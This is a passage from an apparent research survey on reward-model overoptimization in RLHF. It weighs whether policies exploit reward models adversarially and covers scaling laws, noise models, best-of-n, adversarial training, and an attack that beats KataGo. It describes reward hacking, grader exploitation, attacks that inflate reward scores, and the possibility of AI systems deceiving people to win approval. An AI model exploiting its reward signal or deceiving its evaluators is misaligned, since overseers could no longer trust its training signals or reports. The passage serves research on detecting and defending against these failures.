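The margin also determines how much regressional Goodhart counts as adversarial. With the same noisy proxy, 16 percent of random responses have an error of 1 or more, compared with 92 percent of responses with a proxy score of 4. For an error of 3 or more, the figures are 0.1 percent and 8 percent. If a researcher sets a low margin, almost any strong selection will produce overrated responses, even if the reward model has no particular blind spot.

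### What the transfer loses

RLHF has no equivalent of the small perturbation, because the policy writes a whole response and there is usually no nearby correct response to compare it with. The discovery of adversarial examples was surprising largely because classifiers gave different labels to two images that looked identical to people. Overrating a long, flattering answer is a more ordinary mistake for a reward model to make.

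The KL penalty also limits how far the search can go, but it is not a substitute, because it limits how much the policy's distribution changes and doesn't measure whether a response is close to a correct one. In the toy case, the starting policy gave the flawed response a probability of 0.001, so putting all the probability on that response would produce a KL divergence of 6.9 nats. An excellent response with the same starting probability would produce the same divergence. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, the penalty is closest to a rule against suspicious inputs, because it favours responses that the starting policy might have written.

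For many RLHF prompts, there is also no agreed right answer against which to judge the reward model. Brown and colleagues chose the task of telling birds from bicycles because people can do it reliably, and they excluded any image on which the human labellers disagreed. They also warn that a model may be able to avoid all confident mistakes only on unambiguous tasks. In RLHF, two careful readers can disagree about which of two poems or two pieces of advice is better, and requiring unanimity would discard the prompts for which developers most need a reward model.

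Whether a response counts as an adversarial example can depend heavily on which judge supplies the gold score. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked one large reward model, human judges counted 83 percent of the sampled attacks as successful, while two language models acting as judges counted 71 percent and 24 percent. Part of the difference may come from the procedure, because a language model's verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the two responses swapped places. The researchers also suggest that the attacks may have fooled the language models.

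One remedy is to consider only responses that are obviously bad. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as adversarial only if it is gibberish and scores higher than a meaningful reference answer. People can agree that such responses are bad, but this definition leaves out fluent responses that are subtly wrong, which are harder for people to catch.

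### The flawed response under each definition

In the toy case, the flawed response has a proxy score 12 points above its gold score. Its proxy score is also higher than the good response's, even though the good response has the higher gold score. The flawed response easily meets Bukharin and colleagues' stricter criterion too, since its proxy score is 16.3 standard deviations above the average for the starting policy's responses and its gold score is 4.9 below. It is therefore an adversarial example by error, whether or not any training takes place.

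Whether a policy's output meets the search definition depends on whether the RLHF update rule counts as a search, and there is a good case that it does. Black-box attacks on image classifiers improve their inputs using only the model's outputs, and some are little more than guided random walks. The update rule likewise uses only the reward model's scores, and best-of-n is a simpler search of the same kind.

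The objection is that the update rule searches for high proxy scores, not errors. Szegedy and colleagues knew the right label and looked for an input that would produce a different one. The update rule has no gold score, so it can't search for errors directly, and it reached the flawed response only because that response had a high proxy score. The flawed response qualifies as a result of "optimizing against a model" if the phrase means maximizing the model's output, but not if it means maximizing the model's error. The first, broader reading seems more useful for RLHF, because training can amplify a reward model's errors even though nothing in the algorithm identifies them as errors.

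The flawed response does not meet the intent definition, because nobody designed it to cause a mistake. The developer wants the reward model to be accurate, the update rule is only arithmetic, and the toy policy is only three probabilities. Now suppose a team of testers ran the same training on the same reward model to expose its weaknesses. The numbers would be identical at every step, but the flawed response would meet the intent definition because the testers were looking for it. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy to expose a reward model's weaknesses, although they changed the policy's reward to target errors more directly.

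### Adversarial Goodhart and adversarial examples compared

Gilmer and colleagues describe robustness to adversarial examples as one instance of Goodhart's law. This connects adversarial examples to the law in general, but not every adversarial example is a case of adversarial Goodhart, which requires a separate agent with its own goal. The following cases show that the two can occur together or separately. Here, "adversarial example" has its broadest meaning, a large error by the model.

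| | Adversarial example | No adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| **Adversarial Goodhart** | A fraudster in a wig gets past a face recognition system | A vandal knocks over a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash |
| **No adversarial Goodhart** | A classifier mislabels an ordinary photograph of a dragonfly | A reward model prefers the slightly worse of two similar responses |

The fraud example is a real case that Vassilev and colleagues describe. US prosecutors say a man in New Jersey used wigs and fake driver's licences to pass the identity checks of the company ID.me, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. He had his own goal and acted on what the system measured, and the system made a serious error about who he was.

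The stop sign example comes from Gilmer and colleagues, who use it to argue that an attacker may have easier options than fooling a classifier. A car's designers use the signs it detects as a measure of where it must stop. When the vandal removes the sign, the car must still stop there, but the measure no longer shows this, even though the classifier is correct to report no standing sign.

In the dragonfly case, by contrast, the classifier is badly wrong, but the photographer presumably just wanted a picture of an insect. In the remaining case, noise in the reward model has put two nearly equal responses in the wrong order. This is a regressional failure, with no agent and no large error.

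The flawed response in the toy case belongs in the same cell as the dragonfly. It would belong in the fraudster's cell only if the policy were an agent with a goal that the response served. The response and both of its scores could be the same in either case.

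## The view that overoptimization needs no adversary

In the toy case, the flawed response came to dominate even though the policy couldn't represent the reward model. Researchers who reject the adversarial label argue that real training fails in the same way, and that an adversary adds nothing to the explanation if selecting on an imperfect score is enough to cause the failure. They most often cite a 2022 experiment in which Gao and colleagues found clear overoptimization in models they considered too weak to be adversaries. Later researchers have worked out several ways overoptimization can happen without an opposing agent, but newer experiments complicate one of the 2022 results.

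### The 2022 experiment

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. They scored pairs of the policy's responses with it and always labeled the higher-scoring response as preferred, which produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons. They held out 10 percent for validation and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest.

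In most runs the policy had 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers optimized it against each proxy with PPO and with best-of-n. They set the KL penalty to zero except in runs that tested the penalty. Afterwards they shifted all the scores so that the starting policy's average was zero.

Under both methods, the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple formulas fitted the gold score R:

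best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and β sets how quickly the improvement runs out. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold near d = 0 because its slope is infinite there.

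Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/2β. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. Substituting these distances into the formulas gives each peak's height.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/4β | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
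| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | α/β | e^(α/β) |

For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at a distance d of α/2β, although one caption in the paper gives this value as the maximum score itself. Since KL is d squared, the gain from best-of-n falls to zero at four times the KL of its peak, and the gain from reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, while α hardly changed in the reinforcement learning runs. A small change in β can move the peak a long way because β appears in an exponent. If α is 1, for example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises the best gold score from 1.36 to 1.79.

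### How Gao and colleagues classified the fall

Gao and colleagues then compared their results with the four types of Goodhart failure. For the regressional type, they assumed that the proxy score X̂ is the gold score X plus independent noise Z. If X and Z are both normal, then

E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The fraction at the end is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of X from X̂. It equals the covariance of X and X̂ divided by the variance of X̂, and the covariance is Var(X) because the noise is independent. The slope is always positive, so with this kind of noise the gold score rises whenever the proxy score does.

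The measured gold scores fell, so either the noise broke these assumptions or another type of failure was involved. The researchers mainly attributed the drop to extremal Goodhart. A reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They linked β to this type of failure and interpreted its decline in larger proxies as a sign that those proxies were more robust. They expected causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data. These are interpretations of fitted coefficients, and the same curve could have another cause.

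Gao and colleagues excluded adversarial Goodhart because "the models involved are not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies". They were judging GPT-3-era models and did not test for manipulation. They thought later systems might well become capable enough to use such strategies, and warned that their scaling laws might then break down.

### Noise that is not normal

The other possibility, that the noise broke the assumptions, is also enough to produce a rise and a fall. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied a metric M = G + ξ, where the error ξ is independent of the goal G. They found that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, or how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

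Suppose a selection rule keeps only states whose metric is above a threshold. To pass, a good state (G = 1) needs an error 1 smaller than a poor state (G = 0) does. The table shows how many times as likely the good state is to pass as the poor one.

| Error distribution | Threshold 2 | Threshold 5 | Threshold 10 | Expected goal as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 7.0 | 110 | 15,000 | Keeps rising |
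| Exponential, rate 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | Levels off |
| Power law, density falling as 1/x^3.5 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 | Falls back towards its starting value |

When errors follow a power law, a very high metric almost always comes from a huge error, and a good state is scarcely more likely than a poor one to have a huge error. Moderate selection still helps, so the expected goal rises at first. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on safe selection when the power-law errors are small and the goal is bounded. Even if the metric and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, keeping fewer than the top 14 percent of candidates (roughly best-of-7) may do harm. Safely keeping only the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995.

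Independent noise can't explain a score that falls below where it started, however. Whatever the noise's distribution, selecting for a higher metric can't push the average goal below its starting value, because a better state always needs less favourable noise to reach a given metric. Yet the gold score does eventually fall below its starting value, both in the laws fitted by Gao and colleagues and in the toy case. For that to happen, the reward model's errors must depend on the quality of the response, as they do in the toy case, where the reward model overrates only the worst response.

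Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, came to a similar conclusion about the 2022 experiment. They proved that if the errors are independent of true quality and light-tailed (large errors are rare enough), weakening the KL penalty lets the best policy reach any level of quality, provided that quality has no upper limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed (large errors are more common), some policies have a huge proxy score and almost no KL divergence from the starting policy but are no better than it. Such a policy gives responses scoring above a very high value t a total probability of about c/t, which adds at least about c to the average score, while the KL cost shrinks towards zero as t grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* attributes part of this problem to the KL measure. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves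 that limiting a different measure, Rényi divergence, prevents unbounded inflation of the proxy score for a broad class of heavy tails.

Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, so they think dependence between error and quality probably explains the fall that Gao and colleagues saw. They add that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavy-tailed errors.

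The dependence can be quite mild. In one of their examples, quality is standard normal and the reward model is unbiased at every level of quality. It scores responses exactly unless their quality is between −1 and 1, where it makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. Selecting responses with a proxy score above 1 gives an average quality of 0.74. Raising the threshold to 4 lowers the average to 0.32, because nearly all the responses that pass are now mediocre ones with lucky errors. (At still higher thresholds the average climbs slowly towards 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but better responses within the noisy range are always more likely to pass.)

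*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* also drops the independence assumption. If the goal and the error are jointly normal, the expected goal is a linear function of the metric, so it can rise or fall as the metric increases but can't change direction. It always rises if the goal varies more than the error does. The paper calls this outcome benign because the goal keeps improving even though the metric stops being informative about it among the top candidates. If the error varies more, a strong negative correlation can make the goal fall from the start. With a variance of 1 for the goal, 4 for the error and a covariance of −1.5, the expected goal drops by 0.25 for each point that the metric gains.

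The outcome is worse in a second model, where the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the goal is low. As selection gets stricter, the expected value of the goal falls to its minimum, which is the paper's definition of a strong Goodhart effect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" more loosely, for any case where the metric and the goal become negatively correlated among the top candidates. In both papers, selecting on the metric can badly harm the goal, although the models contain no adversary.

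### A geometric account

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall without random error. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces. A reward function increases steadily in one direction through this space, so a proxy reward and a true reward correspond to two directions with some angle between them.

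An example with one prompt and three possible responses illustrates the idea. Response A has a proxy score of 3 and a gold score of −1, B has scores of 2 and 4, and C has scores of −5 and −3. Training starts with equal probabilities and always changes them in the direction that raises the expected proxy score fastest.

| Stage of training | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Expected proxy | Expected gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
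| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| C reaches zero | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0 | 2.53 | 1.33 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −1 |

The angle between the two reward directions is about 50 degrees. Because it is less than 90, the first stretch of training raises both scores, mostly by eliminating C. Once P(C) reaches zero, the policy can only move along the edge of the triangle, where raising the proxy score means replacing B with A. As the proxy score rises by its last 0.47 points, the gold score falls by 2.33.

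The earlier toy case, where the angle is 156 degrees, has a different mechanism. The gold score rose at first only because the starting policy rarely gave the flawed response. If the responses had started with equal probabilities, the score would have fallen immediately.

Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 tests in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated rewards. In 19.3 percent of the tests, the true reward rose and then fell. The policies were exact solutions for a finite set of states, with no neural network that could have represented the proxy or formed a goal. The percentage depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, so it doesn't show how often RLHF overoptimizes.

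They also derived a rule for stopping training before the true reward falls. It requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops once the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the example above, the proxy gains 6.16 per unit on the first stretch and 0.71 along the edge. With θ set to the true angle, the cut-off is 4.76, so training stops at the corner, where the gold score peaks. The rule prevented every such drop in the experiments, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the attainable reward on average, depending on the environment.

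### Best-of-n overoptimizes although nothing learns

The best-of-n result gives this view the most direct support of the 2022 results. Gao and colleagues use the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as an example. Among ten answers from the policy, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the answer's gold score was 0.48. Among 100 answers, and again among 1,000, the proxy scored an answer about a tornado highest, at 0.90, but the answer's gold score was −0.34.

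The policy sampled both answers from the same distribution. It received no feedback, so it couldn't have adapted to the proxy. Single prompts give erratic results, and the gold score for the riddle recovered at higher values of n, but the average over many prompts followed the fitted curve.

Other researchers have found the same pattern without using a reward model as the gold standard. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applied best-of-n to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, and accuracy rose and then fell as n increased. Accuracy kept improving when the selection step subtracted an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty from each score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways the true reward can change as selection gets stronger: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. *Tail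 Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses extreme value statistics to work out when best-of-n keeps improving results and when it starts to make them worse.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a more extreme case. They simulated a simple recommendation algorithm with one adjustable number, drew 100,000 values for that number, and picked the best according to a metric that underestimated how addictive the recommendations were. The metric had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The chosen value scored 61,099 on the metric but only 986 on the goal. Another value would have scored 56,539 on the goal.

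These results show that overoptimization doesn't require a policy that learns, let alone one that schemes, but they don't rule out that a trained policy adds to it. Comparing best-of-n and reinforcement learning at the same proxy score is one way to check. If the trained policies were working against the proxy, one might expect them to lose more gold score for each point of proxy score. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores than best-of-n but peaked at a higher gold score.

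The comparison is limited, however, because best-of-n can only choose among responses sampled from the starting policy, whereas a long run of reinforcement learning can reach responses that this sampling would almost never produce. If manipulation appeared only in those responses, the best-of-n results would not reveal it.

### Do larger policies overoptimize more?

If policies manipulated their reward models, more capable policies would presumably do it better. Gao and colleagues therefore compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. Their gold scores also peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The pattern was similar whether the proxy reward model had 12 million or 3 billion parameters.

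The researchers had expected the larger policy to overoptimize substantially faster. One explanation they suggest is that RLHF resembles Bayesian inference, as Korbak and colleagues had argued, with the starting policy as the prior. A larger policy would then provide a better prior without putting more pressure on the reward model.

Two sizes are a thin basis for a trend, and Gao and colleagues say so themselves. Later researchers have nonetheless relied on the result. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), for example, cites it to justify experiments on a policy with only 410 million parameters. The newer evidence is mixed:

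| Study | Policy sizes | Result for larger policies |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2B and 6B | Almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores |
| *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) | 7B, 14B and 32B | Exploitation of the grader grows at a comparable rate |
| Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* | 0.6B to 8B | Depends on the type of reward model |

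The rubric study trained policies on medical questions, using a language model to check each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of stronger models then checked the same answers. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate for all three sizes.

Raychev and colleagues trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges instead of a numerical reward model. Larger policies reached higher gold ratings when the judges gave only a verdict, but their ratings peaked sooner when the judges reasoned first. In that second case, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320. The two smaller policies were still near their peaks when the run ended around step 460. The researchers suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they don't identify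 a mechanism. They also compared peaks by training step, whereas Gao and colleagues compared them by KL divergence. A larger policy that changed more with each step could peak earlier without being any better at finding weaknesses.

Manipulation might also appear only above some level of ability, in which case two policies below that level would look alike. In the coding tasks of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, visible hacking appeared only at model sizes where the model could also, when asked, predict what the evaluator would accept. Hacking was already substantial at 7 billion parameters, slightly more than the larger of the two policies in the 2022 experiment had. Gao and colleagues' result can't rule out such a threshold, but the tasks and training in the two studies differed too much to conclude that the 2022 policies were just below one.

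The size test also provides only limited evidence. If a larger policy overoptimized faster, that would hardly suggest an adversary, because it might just be learning faster from the same scores, with no goal of its own. Equal rates are still some evidence against an adversary.

### Limits of the gold score and of the definition

When the gold standard is itself a reward model, a policy can find a weakness that the proxy and gold models share, and researchers will see an improvement because both scores rise. The riddle suggests such a weakness, since the gold model gave an answer about a pothole 0.55 and the correct answer, a sponge, only 0.48. Raychev and colleagues found a clearer sign in one of their experimental settings, where 94 percent of the stories from the highest-rated version of a policy began with the same line and the gold judge still rated them highly.

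Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiment measures the difference between the proxy and the labels, but not the difference between the labels and what people really want. They give the example of a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that only appeared to grasp a ball. Fooling the human judge is arguably the failure that looks most adversarial, and an experiment without human judges can't detect it. This weakens their result as evidence about RLHF in general, but not as evidence that the curves they measured can arise without an adversary.

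Their definition of adversarial Goodhart, that the policy "actively manipulates the proxy", is looser than Manheim and Garrabrant's because it doesn't mention a goal. This should make adversarial Goodhart harder to rule out, so if their models were too weak to meet even this definition, they were presumably too weak to meet the original one. But the definition depends mostly on the word "actively", and they give no test for it. Active manipulation would be present throughout their reinforcement learning runs if it included every learned habit that inflates the proxy score. If it requires the policy to represent the proxy and choose its responses accordingly, detecting it would mean looking inside the policy, and the 2022 experiment measured only the policy's outputs.

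### The 2026 revision of the scaling laws

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, explain the size of the possible gain by how much the developer knows. In their model, each possible response has a gold score drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The starting policy doesn't know the scores. A new policy may use M comparisons between pairs of responses, and its KL divergence from the starting policy may be at most K. They prove that its expected gain is at most

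σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The limit from K grows with the square root of K. For instance, best-of-1,000 with a perfect reward model has a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, which allows a gain of at most 3.44 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 3.24. The limit from M exists because comparisons provide no information about responses they don't include. M comparisons include at most 2M responses, so the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant response among these. Once K exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, further optimization can't produce a real gain.

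To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on M comparisons, where M ranged from 600 to 300,000. They used best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses per prompt, and also reweighted the same responses by the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, without training any policy. For the smallest proxy with best-of-n, the best gold score grew in line with √log M, with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. Plain log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, and only the larger proxies gave clear evidence against it. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40 percent.

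Aouad and colleagues conclude that reward optimization resembles picking the largest of many random numbers using noisy comparisons, a process with no role for an adversary. But their theory explains only why the gains run out, not why the gold score falls. In the construction that nearly reaches their limit, the proxy score is the expected gold score given the comparisons. With such a proxy, the expected gold and proxy scores are equal for any policy that relies on the same comparisons, so the gold score can level off but can't fall while the proxy score rises. For it to fall, the reward model's estimates must be worse than its data allow.

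### Overoptimization as an avoidable mistake

*Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, by Manheim, argues that developers should be able to prevent much of overoptimization if it comes from drawing poor conclusions and then relying on them too heavily. Manheim loosely compares this view with "mistake theory", the idea that problems come from correctable errors. He advises developers to limit optimization and to check results externally before moving far into unfamiliar territory.

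The 2022 experiment largely supports this advice. Larger reward models and more comparison data both reduced overoptimization, and fresh labels during training should help too, according to a formula Gao and colleagues derived. The KL penalty worked about as well as stopping early, and didn't raise the gold score at any given KL divergence. Knowing when to stop is difficult. Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule, but it requires a limit on how wrong the proxy is, and even with a correct limit it lost a good deal of reward.

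Manheim was less optimistic about causal Goodhart, because identifying causes is hard even with experiments. He expected such failures to appear when AI systems act in complex settings, and to be rare in narrow tests where people have already chosen the available actions. He also doubted that telling a system to minimize its impact would help, because the system would estimate its impact with the same faulty causal model. The essay leaves out adversarial Goodhart, which Manheim calls "arguably more important, but in very different ways".

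## The view that training is adversarial whatever the policy intends

Some researchers count even ordinary overoptimization as adversarial, because they define an adversary by its effect on a model and not by its goals. FAR AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, took this position in a research agenda, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), where it warned that the adversary "might be a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD". SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is the standard way to train a neural network, and it changes the weights in many small steps, each computed from a batch of examples. By this definition, the update rule in RLHF can be an adversary even though it has no goals.

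FAR AI doesn't formally define an adversary, but its argument implies that a model's adversary is any process that searches the model's possible inputs for a high output, and searches hard enough that the model's worst errors matter more than its average error. This definition is close to the search sense of "adversarial example". It includes even best-of-n sampling, and is much broader than Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial Goodhart, which requires an agent with a goal.

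### The argument in four steps

1. Every reward model gives high scores to some bad responses.
2. Training makes high-scoring responses more probable, whether or not they deserve their scores.
3. Even a simple search can find some of the undeserved scores.
4. The reward model must therefore be accurate on whatever a search for high scores will find, even if nobody wants it to fail.

FAR AI supports the first step with evidence from machine learning in general. In 2023 it knew of no system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. The best undefended image classifier labelled 91.0 percent of unaltered images correctly. One of the best defences could guarantee correct labels for only 77.8 percent of test images under tiny changes, and for 54.6 percent under changes three times as large but still invisible to people. Reward models had a similar weakness, and even those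 that developers retrained during RLHF gave high scores to gibberish.

Larger models might make fewer such errors, as the larger proxies did in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. But *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, also from FAR AI, found that size gave only a weak and noisy benefit in text classifiers that hadn't been trained on attacks. Chance differences between training runs could outweigh a doubling of model size, and sometimes a tenfold increase. Size helped more reliably in classifiers that were also trained on attacks.

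The second step only restates what the update rule does. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) provides evidence for the third. The experiment started with rejected responses that a reward model had correctly scored below a preferred one. A search guided only by the reward model's scores made crude edits to these responses, such as swapping characters or repeating words, and kept the 16 highest-scoring versions at each step. Within 512 steps, it raised the rejected response's score above the preferred one's in 93 percent of attempts.

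An RLHF run may find rare responses even without a clever search. A response with a one-in-a-million chance of being sampled has an 86 percent chance of appearing at least once in two million samples, the number in the run by Ziegler and colleagues.

### Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

The toy case with three responses shows why the fourth step requires more than a low average error. The reward model's score is off by 12 points for one response, which the starting policy gives one time in a thousand, so the average error on that policy's responses is 0.012. After training with λ = 1, the average error rises to 11.07 because the policy now mostly gives that response, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

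Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, turn worst-case accuracy into a training objective. They describe a game in which one player chooses a reward model R̂ and the other chooses a policy π:

min over R̂, max over π, of | V_π(R) − V_π(R̂) |.

Here V_π(R) is the policy's expected gold score and V_π(R̂) is its expected proxy score. If the first player can keep the gap below ε for every policy, then any policy with an expected proxy score of s has an expected gold score of at least s − ε. The policy π̂ that maximizes the proxy score also comes within 2ε of π*, the policy with the best gold score:

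gold(π̂) ≥ proxy(π̂) − ε ≥ proxy(π*) − ε ≥ gold(π*) − 2ε.

These inequalities hold however training arrived at π̂, whether the policy intends to deceive its developers or has no intentions at all. The functional view is most persuasive here, because a single property of the reward model protects against both kinds of policy. But that property is hard to achieve. In the toy case ε is 12, so a proxy score of 10 guarantees only a gold score of at least −2, which is what the flawed response gets.

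Dann and colleagues apply the game to RLHF and call the policy the "adversary" that finds the biggest exploit. But an RLHF policy plays a weaker game than the one in their formula, because it maximizes the proxy score rather than the gap. If the reward model gave the flawed response 0.9 instead of 10, the gap would still be 2.9, and their second player, which maximizes the gap, would choose that response. A policy maximizing the proxy score would choose the good response, which scores 1. It would also never expose an excellent response that the reward model underrates.

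Their experiments concern simulators, not reward models. For each of four control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, they trained one simulator on data from a policy that sought out the simulator's errors and another on data from a policy that sought reward. They then trained new policies entirely inside each simulator and tested them in the original environment. Policies trained in the first kind of simulator came close to the best possible performance on all four tasks, while those trained in the second kind failed on three. All of these new policies simply maximized reward, so the difference in their results came from the simulators' flaws.

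Worst-case errors also differ in how much harm they do. FAR AI gives the example of a reward model for a self-driving car that awards 1 point for reaching the destination, 3 for circling the block whenever certain stickers appear on road signs, and −10 for crashing. Exploiting the sticker reward would delay the car but wouldn't hurt anyone.

### What Hendrycks and colleagues asked for, and later versions

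The demand for worst-case accuracy is older than FAR AI's agenda. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) wrote that systems encoding a proxy "must become more robust to optimizers", and equated this with adversarial robustness. They reasoned that a network trained to maximize a learned objective has an incentive to find the objective's errors, much as an attacker looks for adversarial examples. They therefore recommended making learned reward functions adversarially robust and regularly testing them for loopholes, and suggested using anomaly detectors to help decide when to stop an agent. They also thought that advanced agents might come to deceive people without malice, because deception raised their approval scores.

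John Schulman co-authored both this paper and the 2022 experiment that ruled out adversarial Goodhart. The two positions are compatible because the earlier paper is about how robust a reward model must be, while the later one is about what the policy contributed to a particular failure.

Recent papers differ on which model is the adversary. Tamber and colleagues write that the policy in RLHF "can be viewed as an adversary" that actively tries to exploit the reward model. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), the adversary is a separate network that corrupts correct reasoning steps and tries to get the reward model to accept the corrupted versions. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains a "Hacker" policy to find exploits in a frozen reward model and an "Auditor" to detect them. The Auditor then reduces the reward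 for suspicious responses during ordinary RLHF. Researchers designed the separate network and the Hacker to cause errors, so both count as adversaries even under definitions that require intent.

If ordinary training resembles an attack, training a reward model against deliberate attacks should make it safer to use in RLHF. Tamber and colleagues found a modest effect of this kind when they trained reward models against several attacks at once and used them for RLHF. Under a weak KL penalty, a language model judge rated the resulting policies better than those from an ordinary reward model in 46.5 percent of comparisons and worse in 42.5 percent. Under a stronger penalty, the figures were 45.8 and 38.9 percent. The remaining comparisons were ties. The policies also tended to drift less from their starting point. The reward models remained far from secure, since the crude edits still succeeded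 in 63 percent of attempts.

### Ability and incentive to exploit a helper

FAR AI's agenda covers more than RLHF. It divides an AI project into a main system, which will eventually act in the world, and helper systems, which developers use to train or check it. In RLHF, the policy is the main system and the reward model is a helper. The risk that the main system exploits a helper depends on the main system's ability and incentive to do so.

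Ability covers computing power and information about the helper, from a rough idea of how it works to full access to its weights. The incentive is strong when the helper's output is the training signal. It can also come from situational awareness, meaning that the main system knows it is a model in training or under test. FAR AI calls its ratings subjective:

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
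|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, including RLHF | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate between AI systems | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplification, in which an imitation-trained model consults copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

RLHF and imitation learning have the same rating for ability, so their difference in risk comes entirely from incentive. Imitation learning trains a model to match human demonstrations, and its nearest equivalent to reward hacking is overfitting to them, which is fairly harmless. Its drawback is that performance levels off at around human level.

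However, "incentive" here covers both the training signal, which is a fact about the update rule, and situational awareness, which is a fact about the policy. RLHF gets its high rating from the training signal alone, so the rating would be the same for a policy with no goals. FAR AI seems aware of the difference. It puts "try" in quotation marks when it says that the optimization process will exploit a helper that supplies the training signal, even if the main system does not try to.

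### The attack on KataGo

Some of FAR AI's evidence that a weak searcher can beat a strong system comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker started from random weights and played against frozen copies of KataGo.

Training the first version of the attacker took only 0.13 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing too early. The researchers then added a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. When they repeated the training against the patched program, the new attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually rated its chance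 of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

Training this attacker took 14.0 percent as much compute as training KataGo. The attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits (steps of search) per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues judged KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Yet amateurs could beat the attacker, which had learned little except how to make KataGo blunder. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and used it to beat several programs without a computer's help.

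### Later defences

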